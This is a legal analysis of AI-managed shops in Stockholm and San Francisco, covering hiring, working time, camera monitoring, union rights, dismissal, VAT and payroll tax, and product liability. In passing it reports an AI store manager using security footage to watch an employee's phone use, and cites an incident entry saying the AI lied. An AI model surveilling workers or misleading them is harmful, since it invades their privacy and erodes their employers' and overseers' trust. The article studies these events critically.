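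The argument would be stronger against the builder of an AI manager that interviews applicants and chooses whom to hire than against a company whose software ranks CVs. It would be weaker against the model provider, which has no relationship with the shop and may not know the shop is hiring. California's Supreme Court went further in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), holding that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under the state's statute for discrimination it commits as an employer's agent. The shop remains liable in either case.

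### Too ready to hire

Andon Labs' tests indicate that Luna's judgement is unreliable even where nobody alleges discrimination. After the August dismissal, Luna recommended a replacement who, according to Barmann, had missed the first interview and was possibly underqualified. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Andon Labs reran the decision 21 times across several models. The models recommended hiring the candidate every time and treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience.

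Andon Labs then reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee, and in 18 of the 21 runs they wanted to check references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the references but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 runs. The candidate didn't get the job, because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

A trial shift is work, so the company must pay wages for it and provide a safe workplace. Hiring without references is legal in both countries. In California, however, an employer that should have known an employee was unfit can be liable to a customer whom the employee harms. Evidence that the employer's software recommends every applicant would help the customer's case.

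### Safety tasks need people

The Swedish Work Environment Act requires an employer to do everything necessary to prevent illness and accidents at work. Regulations from Arbetsmiljöverket, the Work Environment Authority, require the employer to investigate the risks with the staff, assess them, correct them and check the result. The employer must assign these tasks to managers, supervisors or other employees, and make sure that they have enough knowledge, authority and resources. An AI manager is not an employee, so the company's leadership remains responsible for any task that the company gives only to software.

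If the steam wand on the espresso machine leaks, Mona can record the barista's message, look up the fault and book a repair. But someone in the café must be allowed to switch the machine off at once, even if this stops coffee sales for the day. A barista who must first ask Mona lacks the authority that the regulations require, and the arrangement fails completely if Mona is offline. If someone is then burned, prosecutors can investigate a work environment offence, which requires intent or carelessness by a human.

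A workplace with five or more employees must also have a safety representative, whom the workers or their union choose. The representative can take part in planning changes to how the work is organised. If work poses an immediate and serious danger, the representative can stop it until the authority decides, and nothing in the Act lets an AI manager overrule this.

Petersson says the café passed a labour inspection, but it is unclear whether the inspectors examined Mona's management of the staff or only the premises. An ordinary inspection covers the employer's routines for finding risks, introducing new staff and dealing with accidents, and inspectors list anything the employer must correct. Arbetsmiljöverket does not certify methods of management, so a clean result would mean only that the inspectors found nothing to correct in what they examined. Their records are generally public documents,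 so anyone who wants to rely on the inspection can ask for them.

### A delivery at 5 a.m.

Mona's late-night Slack messages do not automatically break Swedish law, which has no general right to disconnect. A barista who reads a message at 11 p.m. and ignores it has not worked. If the company expects an answer, writing it is probably work, and it interrupts the 11 hours of continuous rest that the Working Hours Act normally guarantees in every 24-hour period. Arbetsmiljöverket's rules also require employers to prevent working hours from causing ill health, and its guidance lists being expected to be constantly reachable as a risk. Holding non-urgent messages until the next shift would avoid most of these problems.

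Mona's delivery was at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, and the driver had no key to the café. Suppose Mona asks a barista with the day off to let the driver in. The barista finished work at 6 p.m. on Saturday and starts again at 7 a.m. on Monday, which would have given her 37 hours off. If she works from five to six on Sunday, she gets 11 hours off before the delivery and 25 after it. She still gets her daily rest, but not the 36 continuous hours that the Act requires in each seven-day period, unless she has another long enough break that week.

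An employer may temporarily depart from the weekly rest requirement because of an event it could not have foreseen, but a delivery booked by its own AI manager does not qualify. The Act also normally requires two weeks' notice of changes to regular working hours. Collective agreements can change many of these rules, but they cannot reduce protection below the EU minimum.

Arbetsmiljöverket can order the company to arrange lawful rest and attach a conditional fine to the order. The sanction fee described earlier mainly concerns excessive overtime. At the 2026 price base amount of SEK 59,200, the fee for ten hours of unlawful overtime would be SEK 5,920.

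The San Francisco store has had similar trouble. Moneywise reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the store's second day and later scheduled an Andon Labs staffer for early on a Sunday when that person was not due to work. San Francisco's predictable-scheduling rules cover only large chains, so a small shop there can change shifts at short notice.

According to TechFeed, Luna also approved a seven-day working week. California forbids employers from causing anyone to work more than six days in seven, except when the hours are short, but employees who know about their right to rest may choose to give it up. The approval could therefore be legal if the worker asked for the schedule, but not if Luna pressed the worker to accept it. Either way, the employer owes overtime for the seventh consecutive day in a working week. At $24 an hour, an eight-hour shift that day would cost $288 in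 wages instead of $192.

Short tasks also count as paid work time. In *Troester v. Starbucks* (2018), a supervisor spent a few minutes after each shift sending sales data, setting the alarm and locking the door. The unpaid time totaled less than 13 hours over 17 months, worth $102.67, and California's Supreme Court refused to treat it as too trivial to pay for. An hourly employee who regularly answers Luna's messages in the evening has a comparable claim.

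### Watching the staff through the cameras

Luna saw on the store's security footage that an employee was checking a phone during a slow hour, and updated the employee handbook in response. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes this as surveillance of employees. Software can examine every minute of footage at little expense, whereas a human manager in the room might have noticed the phone but looks away most of the time.

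If Mona did this in Stockholm, the GDPR would apply. A company may have a legitimate interest in filming the till to deter theft, but it must tell people in advance, film no more than it needs and weigh its interest against the privacy of those it films. Measuring how often a barista looks at a phone would be a new purpose for the theft footage, and hard to justify when the company could talk to the staff instead. Their consent would not help much, because people seldom feel free to refuse their employer.

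California lets employers film the shop floor fairly freely, but it bans recording in toilets and changing rooms and generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A California shop owner could lawfully do much of what Luna did. It would still be wise to let the AI manager see only footage from a reported theft or accident, because it would then have less to misread.

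### The union's right to negotiate

Swedish law leaves much of the regulation of work to employers and unions, and sets no minimum wage. The main agreement for hotels, restaurants and cafés is between the employers' organisation Visita and the Hotel and Restaurant Workers' Union (HRF). It sets minimum pay and adds rules on schedules and overtime. A company must follow these terms if it belongs to Visita or has signed a separate agreement with HRF.

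Under section 11 of the Co-Determination in the Workplace Act of 1976, an employer with a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before deciding on an important change to its business. Replacing a human café manager with Mona would surely be such a change, but switching Mona from Gemini to GPT 5.5 probably would not be, unless the new model changed how the staff worked. The employer can decide as it likes once negotiations end, but it may have to pay the union damages if it skips them.

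A café that opens with an AI manager has no earlier arrangement to change, so the duty to negotiate over changes may have little effect at the start. An employer without a collective agreement must still negotiate with a union over questions that particularly concern a union member's working conditions. The union can also demand a collective agreement and strike to get one, as IF Metall began doing at Tesla's Swedish workshops in October 2023. The company must attend the negotiations itself or through a representative. An AI manager could prepare the figures, but a union is unlikely to accept it as a negotiator, so the company would need a human who could make concessions.

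### Seventeen late arrivals

In August 2026 Andon Labs dismissed one of the store's employees on Luna's recommendation. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The sequence of events suggests that humans were much more involved in the dismissal than the headline implies.

Luna wrote the store's handbook six days before hiring the employee, according to TechFeed. Under the handbook, as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the store 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna had by then lost track of the handbook, and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

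Barmann describes how Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then forbade it, but the employee went anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the store with nobody else in it.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Although the second request was leading, Luna first proposed only a verbal warning. TechFeed reports that the researchers then pointed out that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna went through the full record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) adds that Luna thought a conversation with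 a human would be best.

Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing TIME, reports Andon Labs' position that humans intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical, but Andon Labs intervened twice, and the second intervention led Luna to move from a verbal warning to dismissing the employee. The dismissal was legally the company's decision in any case, and humans also appear to have made it in practice, with the AI manager supplying the reasons.

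Sources disagree about the warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs report that the company's two AI managers had approved all 26 requests for leave and had never warned anyone about any of the 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna may have begun giving warnings after that report, or the warnings may have been about the snacks and the unattended store rather than lateness. A Swedish court would need to know what happened, but a Californian court might not.

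### Seven models and one employee

Andon Labs also replayed the case three times with each of seven models to test whether other models would have made the same decision. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The company concluded that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would keep the employee, Andon Labs tested that model and found that it recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

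With only three runs per model, the results can't distinguish a model that always recommends dismissal from one that usually does. A model that recommends dismissal 80 per cent of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that recommends it 50 per cent of the time would do so in one test out of eight. GPT-5.6 Terra also fits the claimed trend badly. All the runs concerned one employee with a terrible attendance record, so they don't show what the models would recommend for someone who was late three times because of a sick child.

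The comparison still matters to an employer, because changing the model may change who keeps their job. Two employees with identical records could get different recommendations before and after an update that neither of them knew about. The Next Web attributes this recommendation to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the store opened with, while The Star and TechFeed attribute it to Claude Opus 4.8.

Petersson said a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier, but warned that companies are training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals. The store's record so far points to neglect more than ruthlessness. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

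### The dismissal under Californian law

Employment in California is normally at will, so either side can end it at any time. The law-firm guide *WORKPLACE MIAS* confirms that an employer may dismiss an at-will worker for lateness without notice, but adds that dismissal is rarely the first step and that the reason for the lateness matters. The law forbids some reasons for dismissal, including race, pregnancy, complaining about unpaid wages, and using protected sick leave.

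The August dismissal was almost certainly lawful on the published facts. The handbook said only that repeated lateness *could* lead to dismissal, so the employer was free to choose even if the handbook had become part of the contract. The employee could argue that it had, because California courts sometimes infer a promise of fair procedure from an employer's policies. Humans reviewed the recommendation, so Andon Labs also kept its public promise not to let anyone's livelihood depend on an AI alone.

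The employee would have a better case if Luna had tolerated the same lateness in a colleague of another sex or ethnicity. Showing uneven treatment is a common way to prove discrimination, and an AI manager that forgets most late arrivals is likely to treat people unevenly by accident. The employer would then have to use an incomplete log to explain the difference in treatment.

An AI manager acting alone could also break the rules on final pay. An employer must pay a dismissed worker all outstanding wages immediately, and if it wilfully delays, it owes a penalty of one day's wages for each day of delay, up to 30 days. If Luna dismissed someone who earned $192 a day and payroll took ten days to pay them, the penalty could be $1,920.

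### The same employee in Stockholm

In Sweden, the outcome would depend first on the type of contract. The Employment Protection Act allows a probationary period of up to six months, during which the employer can end the job without giving a reason, as long as it doesn't discriminate. The San Francisco store had been open for four months, so a careful Swedish employer in the same position might have ended the employment fairly easily, but ending a permanent contract would have been much harder.

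| | California, at will | Sweden, probationary | Sweden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None needed, but some are unlawful | None needed, but some are unlawful | Objective reasons |
| Earlier warning | Not required | Not required | Normally necessary for lateness |
| Time before the job ends | None | Two weeks' notification | Two weeks' notification of the plan, then at least a month's notice |

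Swedish courts accept repeated lateness as an objective reason (*sakliga skäl*) for dismissal if it is serious enough and the employee understood that the job was at risk. Arriving late for three quarters of all shifts is serious, especially for someone who has to open the store. But an employer that has let the lateness pass for months has suggested that it doesn't much mind, and normally has to warn the employee and allow time to improve before dismissing them. The alternative Luna rejected, a final written warning and two weeks to improve, is closer to what a Swedish court would expect than the dismissal.

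If the employee had received a clear written warning about lateness and kept arriving late, the company could well win. If the warning was about snacks, or existed only in Luna's stored memory, the company would probably lose. The company has to prove that the employee received the warning. A Slack message could be enough, but it would have to make clear that the employee's job was at stake.

A Swedish employer also cannot base a dismissal for personal reasons only on events it has known about for more than two months. If it notifies the employee on 10 August, late arrivals it knew about before 10 June can support the case, but it normally also needs a more recent incident. Applying this rule to an AI manager depends on when the company "knows" what the software has recorded. If only human knowledge counted, a company could let the software collect incidents for a year, and the two months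 would begin only when someone asked for a summary. A court would have good reason to treat the log as the company's knowledge, just as it would if a human supervisor had kept it.

The company must give written notice, explain how the employee can challenge it and, if asked, state its reasons. If the employee belongs to a union, the company must also tell the union about the planned dismissal, and the union can demand a meeting. A court can declare an unjustified dismissal invalid and award damages. If the company then refuses to take back someone who has worked there for less than five years, it must pay them 16 months' wages. One mishandled dismissal could put a café as short of money as Mona's was in June out of business.

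The GDPR would also apply here. Humans prompted and reviewed the August decision, so it was probably not "solely" automated. The employee could still demand a copy of the late-arrival log and have errors in it corrected.

### Rules that would require a human

De Stefano (2025) argues that algorithmic systems strengthen employers' powers in the EU by building them into processes that are hard to examine or contest. Legislators have mostly responded by trying to put a human back into the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end the working relationship or account of someone who works through a digital platform.

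The EU Platform Work Directive typically protects workers such as food couriers. It doesn't cover Mona's baristas, because a digital labour platform provides its service at a distance through a website or app, and the café sells coffee over a counter. A courier managed by an app therefore has a clearer right to a human decision than a barista managed by an AI, and this difference is hard to justify.

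In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces, with humans deciding on hiring, pay and dismissal. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also cover AI used to recruit and manage workers, but not before December 2027.

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying it was too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so no version of that bill could have governed the August dismissal. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* describes how that dismissal alarmed advocates who had warned of "robo-bosses".

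California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated employment decisions. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell workers before using a system to make such decisions and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, which a shop as small as Andon Market will not reach by itself. They also don't apply if a human who understands the system's output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

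None of these rules would clearly have saved the employee's job, because humans at Andon Labs had started the review and approved its result. A duty to give a written warning and time to improve would have made more difference, whoever made the decision. It would also have revealed weeks earlier that the handbook was missing, because someone would have had to look up what should happen after the third late arrival.

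## Tax, bookkeeping and the cash register

The company that employs the baristas also reports their wages, along with its sales and profit, to Skatteverket, the Swedish Tax Agency. The work suits software, since much of it is reading invoices and adding up receipts. The company may leave this work to an AI manager but stays liable for the result, and some mistakes can cost its directors money or lead to a criminal charge.

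### What the company has to file

A limited company registers with Skatteverket for company tax and as an employer. It also registers for VAT unless its annual sales are SEK 120,000 or less. According to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026), Mona managed the café's accounts and filed the paperwork for its tax registration. No public record shows who prepared, checked or signed the tax returns of either shop.

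A company charges its customers VAT, subtracts the VAT it has paid on purchases and pays Skatteverket the difference. It must file a VAT return for every period, even if it has no VAT to report, according to Skatteverket's *Moms*. The monthly employer return lists each employee's pay and the tax withheld from it. The company also owes employer contributions, normally 31.42 per cent of the wage. Company tax is 20.6 per cent of profit. A café that loses money pays none and can usually deduct the loss from later profits.

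| Duty | When | What a mistake costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| VAT return | Usually every quarter for a small café, with April to June due on 17 August | 20% of the missing tax |
| Employer return | Every month, normally by the 12th | 20% of the missing tax |
| Income tax return | Once a year | 40% of the missing tax |
| Certified cash register | Every cash or card sale | SEK 12,500, or 25,000 for a repeat within a year |
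| Staff register | Every working day | SEK 12,500, plus 2,500 for each person missing |
| Bookkeeping | Cash takings by the next working day; records kept for seven years | No fixed fee, but neglect can be a crime |

If a return is only late, the fee is lower, at SEK 625 for a VAT or employer return and SEK 6,250 for a limited company's income tax return.

### Two tax rates for the same bun

Sweden halved the VAT on food from 12 to 6 per cent on 1 April 2026, 17 days before the café opened. Parliament approved the cut until 31 December 2027 (Riksdagen, *Temporarily reduced VAT on food*). Under verksamt.se's *Temporarily reduced VAT on food*, a takeaway bun is a food product with 6 per cent VAT, but the same bun eaten at a table is part of a service, which still carries 12 per cent. Wine, spirits and strong beer stay at 25 per cent.

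Swedish shop prices include VAT, so the tax is 6/106 of the price at the lower rate and 12/112 at the higher. Suppose the café sells SEK 1,060 of takeaway food and SEK 2,240 of eat-in food in a day, slightly more in total than its April average.

| | Correct rates | 6% on everything | 12% on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on takeaway sales | SEK 60.00 | SEK 60.00 | SEK 113.57 |
| VAT on eat-in sales | SEK 240.00 | SEK 126.79 | SEK 240.00 |
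| VAT for the day | SEK 300.00 | SEK 186.79 | SEK 353.57 |
| Error | None | SEK 113.21 too little | SEK 53.57 too much |

Over 90 days, an AI manager that applied 6 per cent VAT to everything would underreport VAT by about SEK 10,200, and the surcharge would add about SEK 2,040. If it applied 12 per cent to everything, the company would overpay by about SEK 4,800, which it could probably get back. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that Poland could not stop a gym operator from correcting too high a rate just because the operator had issued till receipts instead of invoices.

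Both errors are easy to make. According to the government's bill, *Tillfälligt sänkt mervärdesskatt på livsmedel* (Regeringen, 2025), food and restaurant meals had carried the same VAT rate since 2012, so a model trained on older Swedish tax texts would have learned a single rate for both. FAR, the accountants' professional body, warned the government of a clear risk of unintentional errors, partly because the cut is temporary. The AI manager also cannot tell where a customer will eat unless the barista asks and presses the right button.

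Some of what a café sells isn't food. The startup that paid $317 to have a pastry named after it was buying advertising, which carries 25 per cent VAT. If the price, about SEK 3,000, included the tax, the café owed about SEK 600 in VAT. An AI manager that classed the deal as a pastry sale would have reported about SEK 170.

### Three hundred prepaid coffees

The customer who bought 300 coffee codes for $952 paid about SEK 9,000, or SEK 30 a coffee, at the exchange rate PYMNTS used. When the café owes VAT on that money depends on the kind of voucher it sold. Regeringen's *Mervärdesskatteregler för vouchrar*, the bill behind the Swedish rules, defines a single-purpose voucher as one where the amount of VAT and the country of sale are known when the company issues it. VAT on a single-purpose voucher falls due when the company sells it. Any other voucher is multi-purpose, and VAT falls due when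 a customer uses it.

Each code was for one coffee at one café, so the country where VAT was due was certain, but the amount was uncertain if customers could either drink the coffee in the café or take it away. On the wording of the definition, that uncertainty makes the codes multi-purpose vouchers, so the café owed no VAT on the day it sold them. It owes SEK 1.70 each time someone uses a code for a takeaway coffee and SEK 3.21 each time someone drinks the coffee in the café. Before April 2026, when both rates were 12 per cent, the same codes would have been single-purpose vouchers and the café would have owed SEK 964 immediately.

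The café therefore has to count how many codes customers use and where they drink the coffee. If they use 120 for takeaway and 80 in the café, the VAT comes to SEK 461. If nobody ever uses the other 100, the company keeps what customers paid for them and normally owes no VAT on it.

The accounts should record the codes as a liability, not income, until customers exchange them for coffee. If the café's reported sales of SEK 44,000 in its first two weeks included the codes, about a fifth of that sum was payment for coffee it might not yet have served.

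### The till, the staff register and the books

A café that takes cash or cards needs a cash register that its manufacturer has declared compliant. The register must be connected to a control unit, which stores data about each receipt, and the company must report the register to Skatteverket. According to Skatteverket's *Vissa verksamheter är undantagna från kravet på kassaregister*, businesses with cash and card sales of up to SEK 236,800 in 2026, or about SEK 650 a day, are exempt. The café sold nearly five times that daily amount in April. In November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, so its sales may have fallen close to the limit.

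Inspectors can arrive unannounced. According to Skatteverket, they may count customers, make anonymous test purchases, check that staff offer receipts and count the money in the till. If a customer orders from Mona through the handset and the barista hands over the coffee without ringing it up, the company risks the fee of SEK 12,500, even though its AI manager did nothing wrong.

Cafés must also keep a register of who is working on the premises and when. Under Skatteverket's *Personalliggare, restaurang*, it covers everyone who takes part in the business, not just employees. The company may let someone else keep the register but remains responsible for it. PYMNTS reports that a barista came in on his day off for Mona's emergency order, which was delivered at 5 a.m. His hours belonged in the register, but an AI manager that filled it in from its own shift schedule would have left him out.

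Someone on site must be able to show the staff register to an inspector, according to Skatteverket's *Så fungerar personalliggare i verksamhetslokaler*. Mona works in 30-minute cycles, so a register that only Mona could open might not be available in time. If an inspector found two unrecorded baristas at work, the fee would be SEK 17,500.

The Bookkeeping Act of 1999 requires a supporting document for every transaction. An AI manager should be able to process invoices it receives by email, but it is likely to have more trouble with paper receipts collected by baristas. The company also has to keep the records for seven years, during which it may change its AI model several times and its agent builder may go out of business, so it should keep them in an ordinary accounting system that a human can open without going through the AI manager.

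### One invoice entered twice

Suppose an AI manager books a café's invoice for an espresso machine twice, once when the invoice arrives and again when the seller sends a reminder. The machine cost SEK 125,000, including SEK 25,000 in VAT. During the quarter the café charged its customers SEK 27,000 in VAT and paid SEK 35,000 on its purchases, including the machine, so Skatteverket should refund SEK 8,000. Because of the duplicate, the café's VAT return claims SEK 33,000.

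The company has to repay SEK 25,000 and pay a surcharge of SEK 5,000. Skatteverket doesn't need to show that anyone was careless, because a clearly wrong figure is normally enough under the wording in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i skatteförfarandelagen (2011:1244)* (2026), in force since 1 April. The exception is VAT reported on a transaction that was part of a VAT fraud, which counts as incorrect information only if the company knew or should have known of the fraud. This is a risk for an AI manager that buys from the cheapest wholesaler without checking who it is.

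Skatteverket's *Uppgifter som har lämnats för någon annans räkning*, a section of an older handbook, explains that a return filed for a company counts as the company's own unless the person filing it obviously lacked authority. Legislators intended this rule to let Skatteverket impose the surcharge even when an unauthorised person had filed. If the lack of authority is obvious, the document does not count as a return. A paper return signed "Mona, AI manager" could fall under this exception, and the company would then have filed nothing by the deadline.

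The company avoids the surcharge if it corrects the duplicate on its own initiative, before it has reason to think that Skatteverket has noticed. Skatteverket's *Skattetillägg för företag* also allows relief if the error came from misjudging a rule or if the surcharge is out of proportion to the error. Partial relief normally cuts the surcharge to a half or a quarter. A company that misunderstood the new food rates could argue that it misjudged a rule, but a duplicated invoice involves no difficult rule.

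### The director who never checked

If the café goes bankrupt before repaying the SEK 25,000, Skatteverket can ask a court to make the company's representatives pay. They are liable only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, lists as representatives directors, managing directors and anyone with both decisive influence over the company and a substantial economic interest in it. An agent builder that decided which bills a client's café paid and took a share of its profits might count as a representative.

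A director can be liable for a false tax return that someone else filed. *HFD 2019 ref. 38* (2019), a ruling by Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen), concerned a perfume retailer that had wrongly deducted SEK 108,000 in VAT on the purchase of a business. The managing director had signed the return, but the Swedish tax agency, Skatteverket, claimed the money from the only other board member. An appeal court found that the statute covered only the person who had given the false information. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed because the rule exists to secure tax claims. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the board member had been grossly negligent.

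The reasoning applies at least as well to a director who leaves the filing to software, because software cannot share the liability. Whether failing to check is *gross* negligence is a harder question. In the perfume case, the court of first instance thought it was, because the sum was large for the company and the tax question was not difficult. A dissenting appeal judge added that buying a business is a major event, so the board member should have been particularly attentive.

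By that standard, a director who never looked at the espresso return would be in a weak position. A refund of SEK 33,000 is more than all the VAT the café charged in the quarter, and anyone who glanced at the purchase list would have seen two identical machines. A director who knew that the AI manager placed duplicate orders had more reason to look. A few buns taxed at the wrong rate are different, because even a careful director could miss them. No Swedish court appears to have decided such a case involving an AI manager.

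The rule on unpaid tax is harsher. Suppose two baristas earn SEK 25,000 each in a month. The company owes SEK 26,710, made up of SEK 15,710 in employer contributions and SEK 11,000 in tax withheld from their wages. The AI manager pays the bakery and the landlord first, leaving too little to pay the tax debt on the due date. According to Skatteverket's *Betalningsansvar för juridiska personers obetalda skatter och avgifter*, the company's representatives avoid personal liability if by that day they have acted to settle its tax debts, for example by applying for bankruptcy or a company reorganisation. Otherwise they risk owing the whole sum themselves. To act in time, a human has to know the due date and the bank balance.

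Delegating the daily work is a poor defence in tax cases too. Skatteverket describes an older case in which a liquidator had authorised someone else to run a company that then failed to pay its taxes. The district court found the liquidator grossly negligent and personally liable, and the court of appeal agreed. He was liable even though he had given a power of attorney to a competent human, so a director is unlikely to avoid liability by giving an AI manager a payment card.

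Critics call this liability almost strict. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Det skatterättsliga företrädaransvaret* surveyed 460 court cases and found that Skatteverket still won a high share. Skatteverket responds that many representatives of companies with tax debts never face a claim. Its success rate may be high partly because it picks its strongest cases, but a director whose company has missed a payment still risks a claim.

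Parliament softened the rules in 2026 but did not define gross negligence, a step the government had decided against, according to Skatteutskottet's *Det skatterättsliga företrädaransvaret*. Since 30 June, under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i skatteförfarandelagen (2011:1244)* (2026), a court must release a representative from all or part of the liability if it would be unreasonable. The court considers, among other things, whether the representative had neither a stake in the company nor decisive influence over it. That could help a Swedish resident whom a foreign owner has put on the board.

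Representatives can also apply for two months' respite before their liability for unpaid tax begins. Skatteverket normally grants it, but an earlier respite or other unpaid taxes of SEK 29,600 or more count against the applicant. The respite doesn't cover refunds obtained with false figures.

### When a tax error becomes a crime

Tax offences, like food offences, require a human offender. A director who signs a return knowing that it counts the espresso machine twice commits the intentional offence. If the director signs without reading it and a court considers that grossly negligent, the penalty under the Tax Offences Act, as worded in Svensk författningssamling, is a fine or up to a year in prison. Failing to file a VAT or employer return through gross negligence can also be a crime, but ordinary carelessness is not a tax offence.

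The bookkeeping offence in chapter 11 of the Criminal Code is easier to commit than a tax offence, because ordinary carelessness is enough. It carries up to two years in prison if the books are too poor to show the company's results or financial position even broadly. One duplicated invoice is unlikely to make them that poor, but a summer of unrecorded emergency purchases might. A director who never checks an AI manager's books is therefore more exposed to prosecution for the books than for the tax return based on them.

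If the AI manager filed a false return without any human seeing it, a prosecutor would probably look at the director's decision to give it access to the filing system and at what the director knew about its earlier mistakes. Correcting the return voluntarily generally removes criminal liability for the false figure, so a director who finds an error has good reason to report it before Skatteverket asks.

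### Sales tax and payroll tax in San Francisco

The United States has no VAT, but California taxes the final sale of most goods. The combined rate in San Francisco is 8.625 per cent in 2026, so a $20 candle from Luna's store costs $21.73. Tinned seafood is exempt as food. A cold sandwich from a Californian café is generally taxable if the customer eats it there and exempt as takeaway, so the café has to ask which. If an AI manager fails to add the tax, the shop still owes it.

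Payroll tax is the greater danger for individuals. An employer withholds income tax and the workers' share of Social Security and Medicare contributions, and holds both for the federal government. Under section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code, a "responsible person" who wilfully fails to pay this money over owes a penalty equal to the full unpaid amount. Two full-time workers at $24 an hour together earn about $8,320 a month. Their share of the contributions is $636, so with $800 in withheld income tax, the penalty would be $1,436 for each unpaid month. The penalty does not include the employer's own contributions, which a Swedish director can be required to pay.

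American courts decide who is liable by looking at who had the power to choose which bills to pay, whatever that person's title. An owner who lets an AI manager choose still has that power. A director with no say over payments may not be liable. In Sweden, however, a seat on the board is enough to count as a representative.

A person acts wilfully if they know the taxes are unpaid and pay other creditors first, even if they don't intend to cheat. Many courts also accept reckless disregard of an obvious risk. A founder who received a notice about missing payroll tax and let Luna keep paying for candles would probably meet that test.

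## Injury claims and recourse against the AI's makers

Emrah Karakaya asked in the press who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning. The customer can claim compensation from the café without showing that anyone was careless. It is harder to say who should ultimately bear the cost. The café may want to recover the compensation from the food supplier, the agent builder or the model provider, and the customer may need to claim from one of them if the café has no money left.

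Suppose a customer buys a chicken sandwich, falls ill the next day and tests positive for salmonella. Her claim is SEK 12,000, made up of SEK 7,000 for lost income, SEK 1,000 for care and medicine, and SEK 4,000 for pain and suffering. The café bought the chicken ready-cooked, with a few bacteria already in it. The sandwich then spent the morning on the cold plate that Mona chose instead of a fridge. In this example, the plate was too warm, so the bacteria multiplied.

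### Proving that it was the sandwich

A sandwich with enough salmonella to make someone ill is clearly defective. Connecting the illness to that sandwich is harder, because symptoms can take several days to appear and the customer has eaten other meals. Her best evidence would be a leftover half of the sandwich in her fridge, or other customers infected with the same strain.

Sweden's planned Product Liability Act would make this easier. Under the government's August draft, a court would presume that a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The court would also presume a defect if one is probable and full proof is impossible or particularly difficult. It would presume causation if the injury is typical of the defect. The café could rebut either presumption.

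Svensk Försäkring (2025), the Swedish insurers' association, wanted the government to look more closely at how far claimants could combine these presumptions. Its response, *En ny produktansvarslag*, concerned an earlier version of the proposal. The worry is reasonable, because a customer with no leftovers might argue that the sandwich was probably contaminated and that salmonella is the typical result, and so win without fully proving either point. But a café that keeps good temperature records can use them to answer her, and she can get such records only from the café.

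The EU directive behind the Act therefore lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. In this case it could cover the temperature log, the supplier's invoices and Mona's messages to the baristas. If the café disobeys, the court presumes that the sandwich was defective. A café that licenses its AI manager should make sure it can get these records from the agent builder's system.

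The café could respond that the customer left the sandwich in a warm car for four hours. That might show that the sandwich was safe when she bought it, or at least reduce her compensation, since under the draft a court may lower it for ordinary carelessness. Under the Tort Liability Act, however, compensation for personal injury can be reduced only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

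### A start date that Sweden will miss

Sweden will miss the directive's start date of 9 December 2026, which the Netherlands Enterprise Agency tells developers and sellers of AI products to prepare for. The August draft of Sweden's law would have met that date. The government sent its bill to parliament on 15 October, and by the time the Committee on Civil Affairs backed it on 19 November, the proposed start was 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Parliament planned to vote on 25 November and usually follows its committees.

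A sandwich sold in Stockholm on 10 December therefore still falls under the 1992 Act. This makes little difference to a poisoned customer, because food is a product under both Acts. It matters more to someone injured by software, because the 1992 Act covers movable things and a program on its own is doubtfully one. That person generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company, but might be able to claim compensation from the Swedish state for implementing the directive late.

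The new strict liability for software may never cover the original version of Mona, because it has run the café since April 2026 and products already in use stay under the 1992 Act. It is unclear whether replacing Mona's underlying model after New Year would make it a new product.

National rules will also differ somewhat. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that draft laws already diverged on disclosure, on compensation for non-material harm, and on whether a maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. An agent builder with clients in several countries could face different rules in each.

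### Four possible defendants

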